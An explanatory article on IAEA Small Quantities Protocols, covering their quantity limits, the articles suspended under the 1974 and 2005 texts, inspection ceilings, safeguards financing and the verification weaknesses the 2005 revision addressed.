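# Small Quantities Protocols and the scaling of nuclear safeguards to a state's activity

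## What a Small Quantities Protocol suspends, before and after 2005

A Small Quantities Protocol (SQP) is a one-page addition to the agreement under which a state lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The protocol suspends most of the agreement's reporting and inspection procedures for as long as the state has little or no nuclear material and meets a further condition about nuclear plants. The IAEA published the first standard text in 1974. More than a hundred states have concluded an SQP, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013). In September 2005 the agency's Board of Governors, the group of member states that directs its work, called the 1974 text a weakness in the safeguards system and adopted a stricter one. Each state with a protocol already in force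 had to agree to the new wording before it applied, so both versions have been in use since.

### Why states accept safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises in Article II not to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV leaves these states free to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate on disarmament.

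Other governments have little reason to trust the Article II promise without a check, because the materials that fuel a reactor can, after further processing, go into a bomb. Article III therefore requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether on its territory or under its control elsewhere. These safeguards serve only to verify that the state keeps its promise. The article sets no threshold, so a country whose only nuclear material is the depleted uranium shielding in a few hospital machines is as obliged to conclude an agreement as a country with dozens of reactors.

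The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) divides nuclear material into source material (natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium) and special fissionable material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium). Enrichment is the combined share, by weight, of the isotopes uranium-235 and uranium-233 in a quantity of uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and depleted uranium contains less. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as high enriched, and a weapon-maker could use it without enriching it further.

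### What a full agreement requires

States put Article III into practice through a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA). The Board approved the model text in April 1971, and the IAEA issued it as information circular 153 (INFCIRC/153). Because the agency works from this standard text, one agreement shows what nearly all of them contain. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) is a convenient example, with an SQP in the original wording on its last page. Part I, Articles 1 to 25, contains the basic undertakings, such as the duty to accept safeguards and to co-operate. Part II, from Article 26 on, contains the procedures and is the only part that an SQP affects.

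Article 7, in Part I, requires the state to run a national system of accounting for and control of its nuclear material, and Part II prescribes how the accounts work. The state divides its nuclear sites into material balance areas, where it can measure all the material that enters and leaves. For each area it keeps a book inventory, which is the last physical count plus every recorded addition and minus every recorded removal. The operator periodically counts the material present, and the difference between the book inventory and the count is called "material unaccounted for". For each area, the IAEA reports as its technical finding the size of that difference and the accuracy of the measurement. The state reports inventory changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen and sends a full balance within 30 days of each physical count.

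Article 61 requires the state to send an initial report listing all nuclear material under safeguards on the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state has 30 days to send it. The IAEA starts its own inventory for the country from this list and updates it with every later report.

For larger installations, the state must also give the IAEA design information. This covers the plant's purpose, capacity and location, how nuclear material will move through it, and how the operator will account for that material. The IAEA uses this information to decide where to measure and where to place seals and cameras. The duty applies to each "facility", which means a reactor, a critical facility (a research assembly that can sustain a chain reaction), a conversion, fabrication, reprocessing or isotope separation plant, a separate store, or any place where people customarily use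 more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. Anything smaller, such as a university laboratory or a hospital, is a "location outside facilities".

The effective kilogram is a unit that lets inspectors add unlike materials together. The agreement calculates it as follows:

- for plutonium, the weight in kilograms;
- for uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment;
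- for uranium between 0.5% and 1%, which includes natural uranium, the weight multiplied by 0.0001;
- for uranium at 0.5% or below, and for thorium, the weight multiplied by 0.00005.

One effective kilogram is 1 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment, 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium.

The agreement provides for three kinds of inspection. In ad hoc inspections, the IAEA checks the state's initial report and any changes since then, and identifies material that is about to leave the country or has just arrived. In routine inspections, it compares reports with records, verifies the location and amount of material, and looks into any that is unaccounted for. It can make special inspections when the state has reported a loss or when the IAEA considers the information it has inadequate.

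Inspectors' access also depends on the type of inspection. On a routine inspection, they may go only to strategic points that the state and the agency have agreed in advance. Until those points are agreed, inspectors on an ad hoc inspection to check the initial report may go wherever that report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that nuclear material is present. A special inspection can go beyond these limits, but only after consultation and with the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration, and the Board can demand urgent action.

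Even without an SQP, the amount of routine inspection depends on how much material is present, and an SQP reduces it further for states with the least. A site with no more than five effective kilograms may receive one routine inspection a year. A reactor above that level may receive at most one sixth of a "man-year", which the agreement sets at 300 inspector-days, so the ceiling is 50 inspector-days a year.

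### Additional protocols and safeguards conclusions

A CSA covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, but its regular procedures mostly concern what the state has declared. In the 1990s the IAEA found undeclared material and activities in some states with CSAs. The Board responded in May 1997 with a model for the additional protocol (AP), a separate agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access. Under an AP, a state reports on its uranium mines, on fuel-cycle research even if it involves no nuclear material, and on the manufacture and export of specialised nuclear equipment. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to sites and to other places the state lists in its declarations, such as mines and factories.

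Neither version of the SQP suspends any of a state's duties under an AP, as stated in the IAEA guide. The two instruments are easy to confuse because both are protocols to a CSA, but an AP adds duties, while an SQP suspends duties under the CSA.

Each year the IAEA uses all its evidence about a state to reach a safeguards conclusion on whether the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The strongest version, the "broader conclusion", is that *all* nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA draws it only for states with both a CSA and an AP in force, and only after finding no sign of diversion, of undeclared processing or of undeclared material anywhere in the country. Until it finishes that evaluation, it concludes only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities. For 2025 it drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating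 another 63 with both agreements, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

### The quantity limits

An SQP stops operating when the state's holdings exceed the quantity limits in paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153. A state may have up to:

- 1 kg in total of special fissionable material;
- 10 tonnes in total of natural uranium and of depleted uranium above 0.5% enrichment;
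- 20 tonnes of depleted uranium at 0.5% enrichment or below;
- 20 tonnes of thorium.

The Board may raise these limits for all states alike. The limits apply separately to each type of material, so a state that has reached its one-kilogram limit for special fissionable material may still hold its full tonnage of natural uranium.

Within the 1 kg, plutonium counts at its actual weight. Enriched uranium counts for less than it weighs, by one of two formulas:

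- at 20% enrichment or above, counted weight = weight × enrichment;
- above natural enrichment but below 20%, counted weight = weight × 5 × enrichment².

Both formulas give one fifth of the actual weight at 20% enrichment. Below that, the counted weight falls with the square of the enrichment, so uranium at 2% counts for a quarter as much as the same amount at 4%.

Suppose a state has 3 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment in one laboratory and 50 kg at 4% in another. The first lot counts as 3 × 0.20 = 0.6 kg and the second as 50 × 5 × 0.04² = 0.4 kg, for a total of exactly 1 kg. The state is still within the limit because the protocol lapses only when holdings exceed 1 kg, but one more gram of plutonium anywhere in the country would end the suspension.

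The SQP took these numbers from earlier rules on exemptions. They appear in the IAEA's safeguards system of 1965 to 1968, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. There they capped the amount of material that a state could ask the agency to exempt from safeguards. Paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153 has the same function in a full agreement. The SQP uses the figures as a ceiling on all the material a state holds.

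That history may explain why the limits are not a fixed proportion of the amount of material in a bomb. The IAEA measures that amount by the significant quantity, the approximate amount of a material from which the making of one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for processing losses, so it is larger than the mass that ends up in a device. The table compares the limits with the significant quantities. The figures for uranium at 4% follow from the formula above.

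| Material | Most that an SQP state may hold | One significant quantity | Limit as a share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg | 1/8 |
| Uranium-233 | 1 kg | 8 kg | 1/8 |
| High enriched uranium | 1 kg of contained uranium-235 | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 | 1/25 |
| Uranium at 4% enrichment | 125 kg, containing 5 kg of uranium-235 | 75 kg of contained uranium-235 | 1/15 |
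| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 1 |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or below | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 1 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 1 |

The first four rows draw on the same 1 kg allowance, so a state cannot hold the maximum of each. The limits for these materials are strict. The state in the example is exactly at its ceiling and has about one twentieth of a significant quantity. The limit for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, which is also one significant quantity, so a state can have enough for one nuclear explosive by the IAEA's measure and still be entitled to an SQP.

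To make a weapon from ten tonnes of natural uranium, someone would have to enrich it, or irradiate it in a reactor and then extract the plutonium. The IAEA glossary gives three to twelve months for converting uranium containing less than 20% U-235 into finished metal components, and seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal. Both estimates assume that the necessary plants exist and work, and an SQP state should have none in operation. For natural uranium, the arrangement's safety therefore depends less on the tonnage limit than on the protocol's condition about facilities, which was among the things the Board changed in 2005.

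Most of the limits also equal one effective kilogram, the amount above which an ordinary workplace counts as a facility. This is true of the limits of one kilogram of plutonium, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of the most depleted uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. Enriched uranium is the exception, since the 53 kg in the example amount to only 0.2 effective kilograms. A state can therefore reach its quantity limit with enriched uranium long before any of its laboratories holds enough to count as a facility.

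### What the original text left in force

The Saudi protocol shows the 1974 wording at work. The Board approved it on 16 June 2005, three months before it decided to accept only the revised text, and the protocol took effect in January 2009. The operative sentence holds Part II "in abeyance", which means that its procedures are suspended while the conditions last and come back when they fail. The conditions are that the state stays within the quantity limits and has no nuclear material in a facility. Five articles escape the suspension:

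- Article 32, under which safeguards do not apply to mining and ore processing;
- Article 33, on reporting imports and exports;
- Article 38, on the working document (the "Subsidiary Arrangements") in which the two sides set out the details of implementation;
- Article 41, on when to provide design information;
- Article 90, on which state is responsible for material in international transit.

Articles 26 to 96 of the Saudi agreement contain the procedures, so the original text left five articles in force out of 71.

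A state with this text sent the IAEA one report a year on its imports and exports of nuclear material, including uranium and thorium at an early stage of processing unless the trade was for non-nuclear purposes. It had to give notice before exceeding the quantity limits, and six months' notice before putting nuclear material into a facility. Part I still applied, so the state had to run a national accounting system and keep its material out of weapons. It did not have to submit an initial report, accept the designation of inspectors, or let inspectors in.

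As a result, the IAEA received yearly reports of nuclear material movements but no initial inventory. It received no report of depleted uranium that a hospital had acquired before the agreement took effect. If the hospital imported the material later, the shipment would appear in an annual report, but the protocol gave inspectors no procedure for checking it on site.

The facility condition was also loose. It depended on whether a facility contained nuclear material, so a completed reactor without fuel did not affect the state's entitlement to an SQP. If a government decided to build a research reactor and expected to load the fuel five years later, the original text allowed the SQP to remain in operation through design, construction and most of the testing. The state did not have to notify the IAEA until four and a half years after the decision.

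States with CSAs used to provide preliminary design information 180 days before nuclear material entered a new facility. In 1992 the Board made the deadline earlier, requiring the information when the state decides to build or to authorise construction, but the standard SQP kept the old timetable until 2005.

The IAEA now declines to draw any safeguards conclusion for states that keep the original SQP. It reported that in 2024 it reached a conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and that the other 15 all had the original SQP.

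### What the revised text restores

The new wording appears in the IAEA's *Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), Board document GOV/INF/276/Mod.1. It keeps the structure and quantity limits of the old wording but changes the facility condition and the list of articles that remain in force.

The SQP now ends when the state "has taken the decision to construct or authorize construction of a facility". In the research reactor example, the state must notify the IAEA at the start of the five years, and all of Part II takes effect again at the same time. A state that already has a facility cannot have an SQP, even if the facility contains no nuclear material.

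The list of surviving articles grows from five to thirty. By subject, they are:

- Articles 32 to 37, on where safeguards begin and end and which material the IAEA may exempt;
- Article 38, on the Subsidiary Arrangements;
- Article 40, on the inventory that the IAEA keeps for the country;
- Articles 48 and 49, on material used outside facilities;
- Articles 59, 61, 67 and 68, on the initial report, special reports and clarifications;
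- Articles 70, 72 to 76 and 82, on inspections and the notice the IAEA must give of them;
- Articles 84 to 89, on the inspectors themselves and on what the IAEA tells the state about its results;
- Articles 90, 94 and 95, on international transfers.

The revised SQP no longer lists Article 41, on design information, among the provisions that stay in force. The article is not needed there because, under the new facility condition, the SQP stops applying once a state decides to build a facility. Article 41 then takes effect with the rest of Part II.

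| Duty | CSA without an SQP | Original text (1974) | Revised text (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity condition | None | Holdings within the quantity limits | Same |
| Facility condition | None | No nuclear material in a facility | No facility, and no decision to build one |
| National accounting system | Required | Required | Required |
| Initial report | Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect | Suspended | Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the revised protocol takes effect |
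| Notice of a new facility | On the decision to build (since 1992) | Six months before nuclear material enters it | On the decision to build, which also ends the SQP |
| Description of material used outside facilities | Required | Suspended | Required, with updates |
| Imports and exports | Advance notice of shipments above one effective kilogram, and regular accounting reports | Yearly report | Yearly report, and advance notice of imports above one effective kilogram |
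| Regular accounting reports | Monthly when inventory changes, and after each physical count | Suspended | Suspended |
| Reports of lost material | Required without delay | Suspended | Required without delay |
| Ad hoc inspections | Yes | Suspended | Yes |
| Special inspections | Yes | Suspended | Yes |
| Routine inspections | Yes | Suspended | Suspended |

The yearly report on imports and exports is the only regular duty the revision left unchanged, with the same paragraph in both texts. Article 94, which requires advance notice of larger imports, is new to the list but will seldom apply to a state that intends to keep its SQP, because a shipment of any single material above one effective kilogram would by itself put the state over its quantity limit.

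For the hospital with depleted uranium shielding, the change is noticeable but small. The national authority must now list the material in the initial report and tell the IAEA who uses it, where, and how they keep track of it. The agency asks for an update at least once a year, according to the IAEA guide. Inspectors may visit to check the entry, with at least a week's notice. The state may also ask the agency to exempt the material, which it could not do before because the original text suspended the exemption articles.

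### Which inspections come back

Article numbers describe the effect of the 2005 decision more exactly than the common summary that it restored the IAEA's right to inspect. Agreements with SQP states omit paragraph 24 of the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, which concerns older safeguards agreements that such states do not have. Every later article is therefore numbered one lower than the matching paragraph of the model. For instance, the quantity limits are in paragraph 37 of the model and Article 36 of the Saudi agreement.

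The revised SQP restores ad hoc and special inspections but leaves routine ones suspended. In the Saudi numbering, Article 70 covers ad hoc inspections, Article 71 routine inspections and Article 72 special inspections. The revised text keeps Articles 70 and 72 to 76 in force, but not Article 71. It also leaves out Articles 77 to 81 and 83, which govern how often routine inspections take place and when they can be unannounced. The IAEA guide lists the same inspection provisions for the revised text, as paragraphs 71 and 73 to 77 of INFCIRC/153, where each number is one higher than in the Saudi text.

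The draft first sent to the Board also kept Articles 58 and 69 in force. In the protocol's numbering, these are the general clauses that require a state to provide reports and entitle the agency to inspect. Each refers to a series of articles, including several that the SQP suspends. The IAEA secretariat removed both after comments from member states. An IAEA official said in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Closes Safeguards Loophole* that the aim was to avoid appearing to add unintended obligations, and that keeping the two requirements "would not have added anything substantial".

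The remaining suspension spares a state few routine inspections. A state that held the maximum an SQP allows of every type of material would have four effective kilograms in the whole country. Under a CSA without an SQP, a site with five effective kilograms or less may receive one routine inspection a year. The revised text therefore spares such a state at most one routine inspection a year in each material balance area. The reduction in paperwork probably matters more, since the record-keeping rules and the regular accounting reports in Articles 50 to 57 and 62 to 66 also stay suspended.

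The revised text restores ad hoc inspections, but inspectors can go only where the state's initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is material. If the IAEA suspected an undeclared store elsewhere, it would need a special inspection, which involves consultations and consent, or complementary access under an AP if the state has one. The revised text requires the state to declare its material and lets the agency check that declaration. Wider powers to search for what a declaration omits come from the AP, which each state chooses separately whether to accept.

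When a state exceeds the quantity limits or decides to build a facility, the revised SQP becomes non-operational and all of Part II applies. A state can also rescind its protocol by agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA reported that Saudi Arabia rescinded its original-text SQP in the year to June 2025, and its safeguards agreement now applies in full, including routine inspections.

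## The case for duties that grow with nuclear activity

Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 defines the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or to unknown purposes. The case for light duties starts from that objective, because a state cannot divert material it does not have. A country with 400 kg of depleted uranium in its hospitals holds one fiftieth of a significant quantity. An inspector who spends a week travelling to check it has one week less to inspect plants that handle tonnes of plutonium.

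The IAEA's *Legally bound* (2022) says the agency introduced the SQP to minimise the burden on states with little or no nuclear activity. The IAEA's guide for states with SQPs adds the condition that the safeguards system should keep its integrity.

Inspectors were scarce when the Board reviewed the protocol. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2005* covers 147 states where the agency applied a CSA that year, and 76 of them had an SQP in operation. Inspectors made about 2,000 inspections in those states and spent about 14,100 days in the field, counting travel and rest. All safeguards work cost the regular budget $130 million.

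The agency could not easily hire more people. Shea (2006), in *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT*, describes many years without real growth in the safeguards department's budget. The department coped by giving inspectors computers, posting more inspectors to regional offices and cutting optional inspections. Governments resisted increases partly because of competing demands at home and partly because they did not want an international body to gain powers it might one day use against them. The shortage has since become acute. The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* reports that the United States and China, which together owe 45% of the annual budget, have increasingly paid late. The IAEA's Director General has warned that without significant payments soon the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations.

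Still, the SQP probably saves relatively few inspections. If each of the 76 SQP states had one small site, and the IAEA had made the single routine inspection that a full CSA allows there, the agency's inspections in 2005 would have risen by about 4%. Scarce inspection resources are a good reason to inspect these states rarely, but a weaker reason to suspend inspections altogether, as the original SQP text did.

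### How the protocol arose

The NPT set a timetable for a kind of safeguards agreement that no one had yet written. By 5 March 1971, 63 non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified the treaty, and most of them had to conclude an agreement by the end of February 1972, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for negotiation* (1971). The IAEA's existing safeguards covered particular plants and shipments, usually because the supplier had insisted on safeguards, but the NPT called for a single agreement covering all the nuclear material in a country. In April 1970 the IAEA's Board set up a Safeguards Committee, open to every member of the agency, to work out what the new agreements should contain. Nearly 50 states took part, and the committee met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971.

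Five of the negotiators wrote about the talks for the agency's bulletin. Ungerer, who represented West Germany in Vienna, recalled in *Safeguards* (1971) that states which had ratified the treaty and had no significant nuclear activities wanted a quick result to meet the deadline. States with large nuclear industries had signed but would not ratify until they saw inspection terms they could accept. Countries that had not signed wanted to be sure they would not have to pay for the new safeguards, and some developing countries in the treaty shared that concern.

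The model agreement that came out of these talks, INFCIRC/153, deals mostly with the worries of the industrial states. Part II has 90 clauses of technical procedure, and most of them concern plants, including where inspectors may measure, how long they may stay and how the agency protects commercial secrets. The agreement has no separate regime for a country without a nuclear programme. Such a country could ask for an exemption for material within the quantity limits. If it only mined uranium or thorium, the ore was outside safeguards, which Ungerer counted among the benefits for developing countries.

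The SQP filled this gap without changing the agreement. A government could sign the same CSA as everyone else, fulfil Article III of the NPT, and leave most of Part II suspended. Under paragraph 40 of the model, the state and the agency should bring the Subsidiary Arrangements into force within 90 days of the agreement's entry into force. The SQP also suspends that deadline, so the two sides can put off the slow work of settling the working details until the state has something to inspect.

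*IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards* (2005), a news report from the time of the Board's review, dates the protocol to 1971. The IAEA issued the standard wording later, in an annex to a Board document of 22 August 1974, together with a standard text of the CSA. Both dates can be right if the agency attached such protocols to individual agreements before standardising them.

The protocol had mixed results in bringing states in quickly. At the end of 2005, 76 SQPs were in operation, so many governments had evidently found the terms acceptable. But the IAEA reported that 36 non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT still had no CSA in force at that date, more than thirty years after the deadline for the first of these agreements. Most were small or poor countries such as Vanuatu, Chad and Andorra, the kind of state the agency had designed the SQP for. Light duties made it easier to comply, but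 a government still had to negotiate the agreement and complete its own legal procedures.

### Scaling in the rest of the agreement

The SQP is easier to defend as part of a wider pattern, because the CSA also requires less of states and sites with less sensitive material. The general rule is in paragraph 6(c) of INFCIRC/153, part of a passage on cost-effectiveness. The agency should concentrate verification on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material "from which nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices could readily be made". It should minimise verification of everything else, provided that this does not hamper it in applying safeguards. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, another of the five negotiators, explained that this meant plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Paragraph 6 is in Part I, so it applies to SQP states as well.

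Several detailed rules follow the same principle:

- A state may ask the agency to exempt special fissionable material that it uses in gram quantities as a sensor in an instrument.
- A state has to announce a shipment in advance only if it exceeds one effective kilogram, either alone or together with others to or from the same country within three months.

- Before a routine inspection, the agency must normally give a week's notice. For larger plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and for sealed stores of those materials, 24 hours is enough.

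The SQP applies to a whole country the kind of relief that these rules give to a single instrument or shipment.

### The ceilings on routine inspection

Paragraphs 78 to 81 limit the agency's routine inspections on a numerical scale. Such limits are older than the NPT. The safeguards system of the 1960s, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, allowed no routine inspections of a reactor with up to one effective kilogram, and one a year for a reactor with more than one and up to five. The number then rose by one for every further five effective kilograms, to a maximum of twelve. Above 60 effective kilograms, inspectors had a right of access at all times.

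The 1970 committee replaced most of this table with limits on inspectors' time. Kratzer attributed the change to a widespread wish among members to specify the pattern and duration of inspections more precisely. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing in the same series, wanted objective criteria and complete equality of treatment. A formula can satisfy that demand and still produce very unequal amounts of inspection, because the same rule applies to every state but the result depends on the state's plants.

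Paragraph 78 requires the agency to keep inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. Paragraph 79 contains the limit of one inspection a year for sites with up to five effective kilograms. Above that level, paragraph 80 sets three ceilings, in which *E* is the plant's inventory or its annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater:

- for a reactor or sealed store, 50 inspector-days a year, whatever its size;
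- for any other plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, 30 × √*E* inspector-days, with a floor of 1.5 man-years;
- for all remaining plants, 100 + 0.4 × *E* inspector-days.

At 300 inspector-days to the man-year, the floor in the second formula is 450. The table applies that formula to plants of four sizes.

| *E* (effective kilograms) | 30 × √*E* | Ceiling (inspector-days a year) | Ceiling per effective kilogram |
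|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 450 | 4.5 |
| 225 | 450 | 450 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 600 | 600 | 1.5 |
| 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0.75 |

The floor applies to every plant that handles up to 225 effective kilograms of material. Above that amount, quadrupling the material only doubles the inspection.

One reason for the square root is that inspectors can share their work. An inspector-day is at most eight hours at the site, so keeping an inspector at a plant around the clock for a year takes 1,095 inspector-days. The formula reaches that figure at about 1,330 effective kilograms. Beyond that, extra inspectors work alongside someone who is already there. Paragraph 79 describes the most intensive regime as just sufficient to maintain "continuity of knowledge" of the material, and continuous presence does much to maintain it.

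The disadvantage is that large plants receive less inspection for each bomb's worth of material. A plant with 100 effective kilograms of plutonium has 12.5 significant quantities, and the ceiling allows 36 inspector-days for each. A plant with 1,600 effective kilograms has 200 significant quantities, and the ceiling allows six inspector-days for each. Measurement error, however, can grow in proportion to the amount of material. If both plants could measure their plutonium only to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 1 kg at the smaller plant and 16 kg, or two significant quantities, at the larger one.

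The third formula shows how strongly the rules favour inspecting weapons-usable material. A fuel factory that processes 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year at 4% enrichment has an *E* of 1,600, the same as a plant with 1.6 tonnes of plutonium. The factory's ceiling is 740 inspector-days, or less than one per tonne of uranium. The plutonium plant's ceiling is 1,200, or 750 per tonne. The gap is much narrower in terms of bombs. The uranium amounts to about 533 significant quantities, and the formula allows up to 1.4 inspector-days for each, compared with six for each significant quantity of plutonium.

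Duties under a CSA therefore grow with activity, but they are far from proportional to it. The sharpest change is at five effective kilograms. A plutonium laboratory just below that level can receive one routine inspection a year, while the ceiling for one just above it is 450 inspector-days. Imai wondered whether the committee would have written the paragraphs on inspection frequency differently with more time.

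The IAEA adds up the inspection ceilings across all the plants of one type in a state, so it can spend more time at one plant and less at another. The state may ask for consultations if it thinks inspections concentrate unduly on particular sites. Within these ceilings, the actual amount of inspection depends under paragraph 81 on the form of the material, the quality of the state's own accounting, its fuel cycle, its nuclear links with other countries, and advances in technique. A state's fuel cycle is also a factor in the IAEA's later state-level approaches.

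### Who pays for safeguards

A CSA divides the costs of safeguards according to whether the state belongs to the IAEA. Under paragraph 15, a member state and the agency each pay their own expenses, and the agency also pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request. A state outside the IAEA must reimburse the agency for all its safeguards spending there. A small country that had joined the NPT but not the IAEA would therefore have had to pay for each inspection, and the original SQP avoided this expense by suspending inspections.

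Members pay the agency's safeguards costs through their annual contributions. The 1971 settlement protected poorer members from rising costs, and Ungerer expected it to hold developing countries' safeguards payments at about their 1971 level. This partial relief became known as "shielding", and members without it made up the difference.

Shielding has nearly ended. *The Financing of Safeguards* (2000), a resolution of all the IAEA's member states, divided shielded members into four groups, mainly by income per head, and set their relief to phase out over 7, 12, 17 or 25 years, with the longest period for the least developed countries. After a delay, the phase-out began in 2006 for the richest group and in 2008 for the others.

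The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) contains the figures for 2026. Safeguards account for about €172.4 million of €439 million in assessed contributions. Each member has a base rate, which the agency derives from the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget. The 180 members fall into three groups:

- 26 members pay their base rate, most of them because they joined after the phase-out had begun;
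- 122 members are still officially "shielded", but only the least developed countries among them get a reduction, and pay 88% of their base rate;
- 32 "unshielded" members pay their base rate plus a share of whatever the others leave uncovered.

The remaining relief saves the smallest contributors very little. At the lowest base rate, 0.001%, a state would owe about €1,724 a year for safeguards. A least developed country at that rate pays about €1,517, which saves it €207.

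These contributions depend on a country's ability to pay, not on how many reactors it has or whether it has an SQP. A rich state without a nuclear programme helps pay for inspections elsewhere, and a poor state pays the same whether or not inspectors visit it. An IAEA member's savings from an SQP therefore come from its own officials spending less time preparing reports and receiving inspectors.

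Both versions of the SQP leave in force the duty to run a national accounting system. The usual argument, that a state with a few hospital sources should not need a nuclear accounting office, therefore goes further than the protocol does. The IAEA guide says that every state with a CSA needs an authority to run the system, independent of the people who use the material. The SQP reduces how much that authority has to report to the IAEA. In a very small country, the authority may be one official who also handles radiation safety.

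### If the declaration is wrong

The thresholds and formulas all depend on figures that the state initially supplies. Material that a government hides adds nothing to *E* and does not count towards its quantity limits, so scaling duties by declared material is safe only if someone can check the declaration.

The negotiators of 1971 knew this. Kratzer wrote that a judgement that no diversion had taken place "must rest on objective evidence", not information from the inspected party. A CSA without an SQP follows that principle, because inspectors can verify the initial report before the IAEA relies on it, but the original SQP did not. In *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022) point out that the IAEA could not verify that a state qualified, and in effect granted the protocol unless it had information that cast doubt on the state's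 eligibility. This is hard to reconcile with the proviso in paragraph 6(c) that lighter verification must not hamper the IAEA in applying safeguards.

Defenders can reply that the exemption ends and the CSA applies in full once a state passes a limit, without a Board vote or a new negotiation. If a government secretly acquired 2 kg of plutonium, it would lose the exemption as it passed the first kilogram, and its failure to notify the IAEA would itself be a breach. The agency also gets some information from other states. Paragraphs 34 and 92 of the model require states with CSAs to report their exports of nuclear material and the destinations, so a large purchase from one of these states should appear in the seller's reports even if the buyer omits it.

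This reply works well for a state that develops its nuclear programme openly. A government that orders a research reactor has little reason to hide it, and the full agreement is ready when the reactor arrives. For a state that conceals its activity, the reply establishes what the IAEA would be entitled to do after a discovery, but the agency relies on the same government that is hiding the material to alert it. Export reports do not cover uranium that the state mines itself or buys from a supplier who does not report the sale.

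Defenders have a better answer on routine inspections. These inspections take inspectors only to agreed points at declared sites, so they would be unlikely to find a hidden store in any country. The IAEA says it has limited tools for detecting undeclared material under a CSA alone. Suspending routine inspections in a state with almost no material therefore gives up little. The initial report and the right to check it are harder to give up, because without them the agency cannot tell which states have almost no material. The Board took roughly this approach when it kept the SQP in 2005.

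## The case that the original exemption could not be checked

In 2005 the IAEA Secretariat, the staff who carry out safeguards under the Director General, asked the Board to end the SQP or change it. The Secretariat objected that a state qualified for an SQP by meeting two conditions, on quantity and on facilities, while the original text suspended the procedures for checking either. It did not claim that a country with a few hospital sources needs as much verification as one with reactors.

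### How the exemption blocked its own check

Without an initial report or inspections, the IAEA had only a government's statement that it qualified and a yearly report on imports and exports. In the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (2005), the Secretariat explained that it could not independently verify the government's statement, either when a state first obtained an SQP or afterwards.

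The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reached the same view. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), the Board had authorised SQPs for 90 countries since 1971 without having the IAEA verify that those countries met the requirements. The 76 countries with a protocol in force made up about 40% of the parties to the NPT.

Suppose two countries each purify natural uranium from their own mines. One has 5 tonnes and the other has 50 tonnes, or five significant quantities. Neither trades in nuclear material, so both report no imports or exports. The second country has lost its right to an SQP, and all of Part II already applies to it in law. But the IAEA has received the same information from both countries. The agency would have to establish that the second country's stock exceeded 10 tonnes before it could use its inspection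 powers there, and it would usually establish that by inspecting.

No SQP suspends paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153, which is in Part I and lets the Board call on a state to take any action the Board considers essential and urgent for verification. But the Board acts on a report from the Director General about a particular country, and the Director General would need evidence for it. For most SQP states, the agency had to find such evidence in outside sources, such as satellite images, published research and other governments' trade data.

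The facility condition had a similar weakness, since a state could build most of a reactor before it had to tell the IAEA. The agency also had no right to check whether an existing plant was operating, shut down or unfinished. Inspectors can compare a building with its plans most easily while the walls are open, and they need more elaborate methods once it is complete. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (2006) mentions ground-penetrating radar, which the agency had found useful for detecting undeclared design features and hidden facilities, but the radar has to be used at the site.

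Very small quantities can matter too. In August 2004 South Korea, which had a full CSA and no SQP, told the IAEA about past experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium. According to GAO, the government said the work had produced only milligrams of enriched uranium. The Director General reported to the Board that the quantities were not significant, but that the nature of the work and the failure to report it on time caused serious concern. Milligrams are far below any quantity limit. Under the original text, an SQP state that did similar work with material it already held would not have had to list that material unless the laboratory counted as a facility.

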